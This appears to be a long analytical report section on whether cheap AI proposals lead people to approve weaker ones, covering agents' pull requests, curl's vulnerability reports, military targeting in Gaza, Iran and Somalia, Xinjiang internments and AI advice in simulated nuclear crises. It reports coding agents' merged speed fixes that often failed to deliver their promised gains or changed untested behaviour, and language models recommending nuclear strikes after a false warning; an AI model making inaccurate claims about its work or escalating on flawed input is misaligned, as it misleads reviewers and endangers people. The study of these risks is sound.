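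Besides the pressure of volume, everyone had a reason to approve because the company measured success by merged pull requests. Late in the period, the company also began deliberately sending some changes through automated approval. It had embraced AI unusually early and set no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies may not see the same growth.

### Do projects go easier on agents' code?

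Open-source projects on GitHub let anyone propose a change, called a pull request. Projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also analysed 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them.

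The bar may not be as low as it sounds, because many of these projects may have only one developer, who reads the agent's work without leaving a record. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones had at least one human reviewer, based on Duma and colleagues' counts.

In those reviews, however, people wrote fewer ordinary comments per pull request on agents' work (about 0.43) than on humans' work (0.74). A quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test. An instruction can also express a judgement about the code, so the gap in scrutiny may be smaller than the comment counts suggest.

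Review of agents' changes has also become more common over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human changes. It calculated a rate for each project before combining them, so a few huge projects couldn't dominate the result. The decline is the opposite of what one would expect if growing volume had steadily lowered projects' standards.

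Merge rates can mislead in the same way as the acceptance rates in earlier sections. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests in which an agent's role was undisclosed and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same project, however, the undisclosed agent pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones. The overall gap arose because agents were more active in projects that merge almost everything. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two other within-project comparisons, and agents' changes were merged less often in both. Reviewers may have been stricter with agents, or the agents' changes may have been worse.

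### When a track record replaces evidence

Reviewers may judge the agent more than the change it proposes. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the fixes they reached a decision on. The rate was 37% where the project had never dealt with that agent and 70% where it had already merged at least 20 of the agent's changes. The type of problem and the tests and measurements that came with a fix did little to explain whether the project accepted it.

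A maintainer who has merged 20 good changes from an agent can reasonably expect the next one to be good and ask for less evidence. But projects that accept nearly everything will also build up long track records with every agent, so a link between long track records and easier acceptance doesn't prove that experience lowered anyone's standards.

Projects merged many fixes that didn't work as promised. Qi and colleagues reran 30 of the merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had promised, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected fixes that the researchers could run, only six worked.

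If those samples were typical, projects merged about 75% of the fixes that worked and 42% of those that didn't, which gives a d' of about 0.9. This estimate is rough because the samples are small, and Qi and colleagues chose and tested the merged fixes differently from the rejected ones. It suggests that maintainers can to some extent tell good fixes from bad ones, but still accept a large share of the bad ones. Speed is especially hard to judge by reading code, because measuring it reliably takes repeated runs, and few of the agents' fixes came with a performance test.

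### Much more code, a few more releases

Merged changes still have to be turned into a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools combined, the number of *commits*, or saved sets of code changes, rose by 180%, and the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%. Software releases rose by 30%, but that figure leaves out the most autonomous agents because they can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

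Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review, test and release it. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = (0.5 A⁻³ + 0.5 P⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and P is human effort. With P fixed at 1, multiplying A by 2.8 raises output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

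Human effort thus limits the number of releases, much as the number of investigators limited child-protection cases in Allegheny County. The releases that get through may still be less valuable. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The data don't show whether developers became willing to publish weaker ideas or users didn't have time to find the good ones.

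### Work that nobody would have done

Some of the extra code is for work that people used to think wasn't worth the time. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wouldn't have been done without it. Since they used Claude in about 59% of their work, this added work made up roughly 16% of all their work.

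Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. They also fixed "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code. A separate analysis of usage data found that such fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks. In these examples, people seem to have done more because the work took less time, more than because they lowered their bar for what was worth doing. A dashboard that would save a team an hour isn't worth a day of an engineer's time, but it may be worth ten minutes.

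Whether the extra work was worthwhile depends on the effort of reviewing and maintaining the new tools, which the engineers may not have counted. That effort often falls to someone other than the person who asked an agent to build the tool. If engineers compare the benefit only with their own ten minutes, they will build too much, making the same mistake as the tax office that ignored the harm to honest taxpayers.

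The 27% is also a rough estimate. It comes from staff of the company that makes the tool, who had to guess what would have happened without it. The question wording in the *Claude at Work Survey* shows that they answered in bands of 20 percentage points, so someone whose true answer was zero had to choose "0–20%". Models have improved a lot since the survey, and the share could now be quite different.

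### Projects that raised the bar or closed the door

The curl project first tried to keep bad reports out. It used to pay people who found security flaws, and during 2025 it received a flood of AI-written reports of imaginary ones. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, lead developer Daniel Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the payments on February 1, 2026.

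The quality of reports then improved, but their number kept growing. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025 and that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Ending the payments was probably not the main reason quality improved, because maintainers of more than 25 other projects told him they had seen the same trend. Better AI tools are a more likely cause.

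By late May, curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Good reports were no rarer than before, so curl had no reason to demand stronger evidence that a given report was right. But it lacked time, and it responded to the volume by adopting a stricter standard for flaws of the lowest severity. Stenberg explains that many new reports describe odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and that treating them as vulnerabilities protects no one while making work for everyone who has to respond.

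Stenberg's team considered dismissing all vulnerabilities of the lowest severity, but curl doesn't have the final say. The international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so another organisation could list a flaw that curl had refused to list. Even with a higher bar, curl's October 2026 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, up from nine in the previous one.

One likely reason why curl became stricter while Claude Code users approve almost everything is that accepting a proposal creates work for curl's maintainers but lets Claude Code users get on with their tasks. A maintainer who accepts a vulnerability report has to write a fix, publish a warning and work out which versions are affected. If this explanation is right, having too many proposals to review should push people towards whichever answer takes less work.

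Qi and colleagues identified a group of projects that rarely merged agents' pull requests. These projects rejected 94% of fixes submitted by accounts with no established connection to them.

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and other posts from that time describe maintainers' relief at being able to work on features again. No emergency arose, and several other projects took a similar break. A permanent ban would have been riskier. One of the flaws that curl fixed in October could, under rare conditions, have let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. It was among the worst in the project's recent history, and a researcher at Anthropic had found it with the company's AI scanner.

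## Has AI target generation widened what armed forces strike?

AI has helped armed forces find targets faster, but the public evidence doesn't show how many strikes it has added. Militaries keep most of the relevant records secret. In Gaza and Somalia, leaders also loosened the rules for strikes around the time AI came into use or began supplying targets on a large scale. In Iran, American forces spent the first day bombing targets from a list they had kept for years.

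### From nomination to strike

An air strike usually begins when an analyst nominates a target, such as a building, a vehicle or a person. Others validate it by confirming that the identification is correct and that the target has military value. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it would kill. A military lawyer checks the plan against the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. These steps can take weeks for a building on a prepared list, or minutes for a vehicle that appears during a battle.

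AI mainly helps with nomination, because armed forces collect far more data than people can examine. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. An AI model can search such data and estimate the likelihood that it has identified a militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, argues that analysts should confirm the model's identifications with other intelligence, such as phone signals. It adds that the Israeli military probably has a threshold for when a strike is warranted.

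The Maven Smart System, the main American platform, also helps with the steps after a target is identified. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how it works. Software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video. A user can select the target, compare the available aircraft and weapons, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. People remain responsible for checking the software's labels. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. This is better evidence of speed than of careful checking, since an exercise puts no real civilians at risk.

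In 2019, while American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Without Maven, the commander might never have had to decide whether to attack the vehicle. But the case doesn't show that he lowered his bar for attacking, because he might have given the same order if a soldier had spotted it.

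### Gaza: a list that stopped running out

The Israeli military uses a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to recommend places to bomb. +972 Magazine's investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the military's AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza. He said the military had at times created 50 a year before then.

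Fifty a year can't have been the normal rate. Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in the 2014 war, which would have taken over a century to find at that pace. The number of targets struck in each war gives a better picture:

| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
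| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The target centre was already working in 2021, when Israel struck more targets a day than in 2014 but fewer than in 2008–09 or 2012. So the software didn't raise the pace by itself, but it may have allowed a faster pace to continue. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it was still finding targets after nearly two months.

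Even so, 100 targets a day would have supplied only 3,500 of the 15,000 that Israel struck in those 35 days. The rest must have come from existing files, from analysts working without Gospel, or from Gospel itself if it had become faster since 2021. The public figures don't show how many came from each.

### Lavender and its movable cut-off

A second system, Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with militants, according to Fortune (2024). *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the +972 report that revealed the system, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, officers didn't have to examine the intelligence behind a name before they authorised a bombing. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target,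 just to make sure it was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 errors, and this check would catch only the women among them. A reviewer who approves every man on the list has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 for men, so the software's cut-off score alone determines which men are approved.

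Officers could also move that cut-off. In *‘The machine did it coldly’*, the Guardian's report on the system (McKernan and Davies, 2024), an intelligence source said the number of names depended on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. Officers also described attacking people with lower scores on days when too few scored high enough. One said they were "constantly being pressured" by superiors to bring more targets, according to Space War, a military news site.

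If these accounts are accurate, the bar did drop, but because the list was too short for the officers' commanders, not because the software proposed a large number of targets. Lavender made it easy for the officers to lower the cut-off, because changing one number immediately adds names that analysts would otherwise have had to investigate one by one. The added names would probably be wrong more than 10% of the time, since their scores were lower. Software may also make approval emotionally easier; an officer quoted by The Conversation said that Lavender "made it easier".

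The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". A spokesman said an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target. In its own account (IDF, 2024), the military responds to media claims that the systems select targets autonomously by describing the systems as tools that support intelligence analysts.

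Two human approvals and 20-second reviews could both have happened. But the reporters' sources and the military disagree about whether officers made an independent judgement or treated a name on the list as a decision, and neither has released records that would settle it. The sources are anonymous, Fortune could not verify their claims, and RUSI describes them as contested. An outsider would need to know at least how many names the reviewers rejected and how many of those rejections were correct.

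### What commanders changed in Gaza

Before a strike, the military must judge how sure it is about the target and decide how many civilian deaths it will accept. Commanders reportedly relaxed the limit on civilian deaths after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Two of Abraham's sources said that, in the first weeks of the war, officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative that Lavender marked, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn also reported. They said the military had previously allowed no civilian deaths when it assassinated low-ranking militants. The military accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander, according to the copy of Abraham's report in the AI Incident Database.

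An official who had worked on earlier operations gave +972 Magazine a similar account of the old rules. He said that when a strike on a home was likely to kill five civilians, commanders would approve it only if a senior Hamas commander lived there.

The military also widened the kinds of places it bombed. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of its 2,687 targets were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. It had struck nine such targets in the whole of the 2021 war. Sources told +972 Magazine that the military bombed these buildings to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force also stopped firing warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy", in the words of its chief of staff. The military says that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and blames Hamas for operating among civilians.

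Commanders accepted weaker evidence in ways that did not require AI. One source said strikes that killed civilians had relied on a rough phone location because getting a more precise one would have taken more work.

The effects of the longer lists and the looser limits would have multiplied. Suppose a military has 1,000 possible targets and its rules allow it to strike 5% of them, or 50. Software that finds ten times as many targets would raise the number of strikes to 500, and so would rules that allow ten times the share. Each change alone would add 450 strikes, but both together would add 4,950. Because 4,050 of those would require both changes, no fixed share of the increase can be assigned to AI.

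The reported facts fit this pattern. Lavender's list included many junior militants, and the military usually attacked them at home, often with their families. A rule against killing any civilians in such strikes would have made most of the list unusable. Without the list, officers who had permission to bomb junior militants' homes would have known of far fewer homes to bomb.

### Iran: 1,000 targets in a day

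The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, conservatively estimates in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that together they struck 1,000 targets a day over the first four days. The same method gives an average of 478 a day for Israel in the first 23 days of the Gaza war. The American-led coalition against the Islamic State struck just over 3,000 targets in its first six months. Airwars cautions that such comparisons are imperfect because militaries count strikes, targets and bombs differently.

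CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. But another CSIS analysis, *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, says the forces were working from a long-standing target list, so the speed of the strikes doesn't show that software had just found 1,000 new targets. Maven may have sped up the planning, for example by matching each target with a nearby aircraft or ship, and AI may also have helped to build the list over the years.

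After that first day, the pace depended mainly on weapons. The United States announced more than 2,000 targets in four days, which leaves roughly 330 a day for days two to four. CSIS thinks commanders were saving their long-range missiles, which are scarce and cost about $3.5 million each. The pace rose between days seven and ten because American planes could by then fly over much of Iran and drop bombs costing less than $100,000. It then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House total of more than 13,000 American targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

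Striking 1,000 targets with one long-range missile each would take about $3.5 billion worth of missiles, compared with under $100 million for the cheaper bombs. Switching to bombs therefore cut the cost of strikes far more than any saving in analysts' time could. While missiles are scarce, a longer target list should also make commanders more selective, as it does for any team that can take only a few actions.

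Targets may have become scarce again once the bombs were cheap. CSIS suspects that the original list ran out after about ten days, and notes that new targets take time to identify, validate and turn into attack plans. AI could have added strikes at this stage. According to Klare, Maven combined with Anthropic's Claude model can review reports of bomb damage and produce a new target list within minutes. People can't properly validate a long list that quickly, so checks would probably suffer at this stage.

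### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from at least 157, in CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, to at least 175, in Iranian reports that Airwars cites. Most of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps still did not show that it had become a school.

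AI's role was unclear when Klare wrote in May 2026. He reports a preliminary military assessment that someone had added the school to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times that the mistake was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed human error. CIGI cites later reporting that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. These accounts can be reconciled, because software that compiles a target list from an outdated map will reproduce the map's mistakes.

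The school is therefore weak evidence of a lower bar. The target would have looked sound on the map, so even a strict reviewer who relied on that map could have approved it. To catch the error, she would have had to compare the map with other evidence, such as a recent photograph. A long list leaves less time for that, since 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But if the school was on the long-standing list, analysts had years to check it, so the rush on the first day can't fully explain the failure.

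Concern about such mistakes reached Congress in September. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on whether existing law can deal with military AI and whether people are losing meaningful control over life-and-death decisions. The witnesses included staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They warned that human approval may not ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The figures the United States has published on Iran can't confirm or refute this warning, because they include the number of targets struck but not the number its officers rejected or the time they spent on each.

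### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia offers the only before-and-after comparison with counts of both strikes and civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a version of his article published by Airwars, reports that Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. He compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises his figures, from which one can estimate what the added strikes were like:

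| | Before | After | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 89 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 54 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | about 9 | about 31 | about 22 |
| Share that harmed civilians | 1 in 7 | just over 1 in 5 | about 1 in 4 |

The last column assumes that 64 of the later strikes would have happened anyway and harmed civilians as often as before. If so, the added strikes were more dangerous to civilians than those 64. But if something made all the later strikes riskier, the added ones may have been no more dangerous than the rest.

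The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could also be due to chance. With so few strikes, a difference at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk hadn't changed. Most of the added deaths came from the growth in the number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 added deaths, and a higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

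A policy change that lowered the bar for strikes is a strong alternative explanation for the growth. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes would probably have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without AI. Shabibi acknowledges these factors, and notes that the US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

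Early versions of Maven may also have been too inaccurate to lead to many more strikes. They detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Shabibi cites. It isn't clear whether those figures apply to Somalia, where the military had collected much of the video used to train the software.

Later events also suggest that presidents matter more than software. By July 2026, Trump's second administration was already outpacing the record number of strikes in Somalia set during his first (Osman, 2026, *Trump Is Already Outpacing His First-Term Record Number of Airstrikes on Somalia*). That record had stood throughout Biden's term, even though the US military was expanding its use of Maven.

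### Do more targets lead to strikes, or does demand for strikes lead to more targets?

One view is that armed forces strike more because AI supplies more targets. The best evidence for this is that Israel ran out of targets in earlier wars but not in 2023. An official in charge of Israel's target bank said that year that, for the first time, the military could generate targets faster than it attacked them.

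The opposite view is that leaders who want more strikes demand more targets and obtain the tools to produce them. A 2021 book, whose author Abraham identifies as the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200, proposed a machine that would produce thousands of targets and remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving them. Staff at the Israeli target centre said their superiors judged them by the number of targets they generated. Officers who used Lavender also described pressure from above, rather than large numbers of proposals that they felt obliged to accept.

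Both views can be right at different times, because a strike needs a target, a weapon and permission. More of one adds few strikes while another is scarce, much as extra code adds few releases when nobody has time to test it. In Somalia before 2017, strict rules probably limited the number of strikes. In the first week in Iran, the limit was the number of missiles the United States could spare, and in Gaza in 2014 and 2021 it was the number of available targets.

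Gaza after October 2023 is therefore the most likely case of AI adding a large number of strikes. The Israeli military had enough bombs to drop 6,000 in five days, its commanders had given broad permission, and, judging by past campaigns, it would have run out of targets within weeks without AI. People still decided to bomb on that scale, but AI probably helped them continue for longer than they otherwise could have and extend the bombing to less important targets.

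### Could greater precision offset the added strikes?

Supporters of military AI argue that it makes each strike safer for civilians. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes systems designed to pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. Such a system removes candidates from the list, as the German mammography software did when it labelled a scan "normal". Palantir, the company that builds the Maven Smart System, calls its technology critical to protecting civilians. The Israeli military says that Gospel allows precise strikes that do minimal harm to civilians.

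Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. Total strikes rose from 64 to 153, so to keep the number that harmed civilians at about nine, the US military would have had to reduce their share from 1 in 7 to about 1 in 17. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out a benefit from better tools. The looser rules could have outweighed the effect of an early system that saved some civilians, and today's software is much more capable.

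Greater precision can also bring more targets within a limit on civilian deaths. A source told +972 Magazine that when the general limit was five, officers could strike any target if they expected the strike to kill five civilians or fewer. Suppose a military has 100 targets, and a strike would kill four civilians at 40 of them and eight at each of the other 60. Under a limit of five, it strikes the 40 and kills 160 civilians. If more precise strikes halve the deaths at every target, all 100 fall within the same limit, and striking them all would kill 320 civilians, twice as many as before.

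## Could this effect contribute to a catastrophe?

The worst outcomes that people fear from approving too many machine proposals are mass repression and nuclear war. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could help to start one by overwhelming leaders with information and speeding up escalation. The general argument has five premises:

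1. AI makes proposals for action very cheap.
2. Reviewers respond by approving weaker proposals.
3. One AI model writes most of the proposals, so its errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together.
4. Nobody can undo the resulting actions.
5. No shortage of staff, weapons or money stops people from carrying them out.

Software can now generate many proposals quickly, even in military planning. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the DASH 2 experiment, in which two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle problems in an hour. The programs were about as accurate as human planners, though Breaking Defense (2025) reports that not all of their plans would have worked. In the later DASH 3 experiment, the U.S. Air Force reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable,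 compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. A much longer list of plans can therefore also be a better one, in which case commanders would be right to approve more of it.

The claim that reviewers approve weaker proposals has less support. A single recommendation can lower the bar, as it seems to have done for puzzle-solvers and Kentucky judges, but nobody has shown that a longer list does. The argument may not need this premise, though, because a reviewer who keeps the same bar while the list gets worse also takes many more wrong actions.

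Settings differ in whether people can undo the actions and whether they have the capacity to take them. Australia cancelled the Robodebt debts, but nobody can reverse an air strike. A shortage of missiles limited American strikes on Iran, whereas nuclear-armed states already have enough weapons for a catastrophe.

### Why it matters if errors occur together

Suppose officials approve 1,000 proposals, each with its own 1% chance of being wrong. They will take about ten wrong actions, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose there is instead a 1% chance that the machine has a flaw that makes all 1,000 proposals wrong. The average is still ten, but the risk is very different. A flaw that affects only some of the proposals falls in between:

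| | Independent 1% errors | 1% chance of a flaw that spoils all 1,000 | 5% chance of a flaw that spoils 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong actions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong actions | 0.004% | 99% | 95% |
| Chance of at least 100 wrong actions | practically zero | 1% | 5% |

Even a weak correlation makes a difference. With n approvals, an error rate of p and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the standard deviation of the number of wrong actions is

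√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

For 1,000 approvals and a 1% error rate, this is 3.1 when the errors are independent and 10.4 when ρ is just 0.01.

Correlated errors are more dangerous than independent ones when many mistakes at once do disproportionate harm. A rival country might tolerate ten mistaken intrusions into its computer networks over a year but treat 1,000 in one day as an act of war. If a single wrong action would be a catastrophe, independent errors are worse, because with them at least one of 1,000 approvals is almost certain to be wrong.

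A reviewer can limit the damage from a shared flaw. If the flaw produces 1,000 bad candidates, the reviewer in the worked example approves 100 of them at her old bar and 200 at her relaxed one. Lowering her bar doubles the harm caused by the machine's flaw. She catches far fewer bad candidates if the flaw also makes them look convincing, as when an outdated map shows a school as part of a military base.

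Shared flaws are also easier to find and fix than scattered errors. If 200 of the 1,000 approvals are wrong, checking 20 at random has about a 99% chance of catching at least one, provided the checker can recognise the mistake. One repair may then remove most of the errors. In DASH 2, changing a single algorithm would have raised one system's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. But a check helps only if it happens before people act on the rest of the list.

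### Does one model keep making the same mistake?

AI models vary more from one answer to the next than the argument assumes. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes a test, built with CSIS, in which eight models answered questions about nuclear policy. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, the models gave identical answers on only 43% of prompts, on average. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the paper on the test, cites earlier research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Two officials who consult the same model could therefore get different advice.

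However, a model's answers can vary and still lean in one direction overall. Some models in the test recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time and others only 8%. Models also chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. These tendencies may not be errors, since the questions had no correct answers, but any that are errors will affect everyone who relies on that model.

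Asking one model to play several advisers doesn't provide independent opinions. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had older OpenAI models simulate teams of officials in a crisis over Taiwan. The simulated officials agreed far too readily, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths didn't significantly change their decisions.

### Xinjiang: from a flag to internment

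Chinese authorities have interned Uighurs and other Muslim minorities on a huge scale, without charge or trial, in the north-western region of Xinjiang. *About the China Cables investigation*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes leaked government documents that link the camps to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch says the platform flags people as potential threats by searching data such as ID cards, facial-recognition images and car number plates.

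One leaked bulletin, dated June 25, 2017, covers six days in four parts of southern Xinjiang. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people as "suspicious" in that time, and gives figures for what happened to them:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" centres | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
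| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Authorities temporarily unable to deal with them | 5,508 | 23% |
| Remainder | 419 | 2% |

The authorities interned or detained 67% of the people on the list, or 87% excluding those they couldn't yet deal with. They carried out "verification work" first, but it cleared very few people.

This extremely high acceptance rate doesn't show that the platform lowered the officials' bar. The government had declared a "war on terror" in the region in 2014 and was already building a campaign of mass internment. Officials with orders to detain widely would have approved most names from any source. To tell whether the platform changed their standards, a researcher would need to know how they treated similar people reported by neighbours or police officers.

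A second leak, a list of detainees from Aksu prefecture in Xinjiang, gives a better idea of what counted as evidence. Human Rights Watch analysed the list and found that the "vast majority" had come to the authorities' attention for legal behaviour, such as phoning relatives abroad or repeatedly switching off their phones, according to Rappler. Only about 10% were detained for terrorism or extremism. For many of the others, the only reason listed was that the platform had "flagged" them. In those cases a flag seems to have replaced evidence, although police under the same orders might have found some other pretext.

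The platform could also apply one bad rule to a very large number of people. According to Inkyfada, a Tunisian news site, it flagged hundreds of thousands for investigation just because they used certain phone apps. Checking a sample would have shown that most of these people were harmless, but that would have stopped the detentions only if officials had considered it a mistake to detain harmless people.

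A UN human rights committee heard credible reports that China was holding a million Uighurs. At 15,683 a week, the authorities could have interned that many in about 15 months, though the week in the bulletin may not have been typical. The platform probably helped them find people that quickly. It could do so only because the government had also provided camps and guards, so the limit that protected families in Allegheny County from extra investigations was largely missing.

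China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication" and said the centres were for vocational training and preventing terrorism. Experts who reviewed the documents for ICIJ said they were confident the documents were authentic.

### AI advice in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, tested whether AI advice could persuade people to start a nuclear war. The 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had under two minutes to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

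Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a specialised AI model. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike. Among people for whom the AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

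People's estimates suggest that the AI changed their beliefs more than their bar. Those who had seen only reliable advice now thought a North Korean launch was more likely. Across all the crises, people tended to launch when they put the risk above about 61%, so anyone who believed the AI's figure of 67% had reason to strike without lowering their bar. This matters for prevention because seeing the AI fail once brought launches back to the level of the group without AI.

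The result is alarming, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people launching in the first group, 3 of 34 in the second and 4 of 44 in the third, so about eight people account for the difference. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same warning from a human analyst, so participants might have deferred to any source with a good record.

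Tao also gave the test to two older language models. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. After seeing a reliable system's false warning, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. If one system's assessment feeds into several others, they could repeat its error, and a leader could mistake this for agreement among independent sources. Tao recommends running such systems separately and training them on different data.

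### Do soldiers trust AI more than civilians do?

Larger studies of simpler tasks suggest that military training may help people resist bad advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. They deferred more often to a human than to an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often to an AI when it was described as still being tested. People with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to follow its advice.

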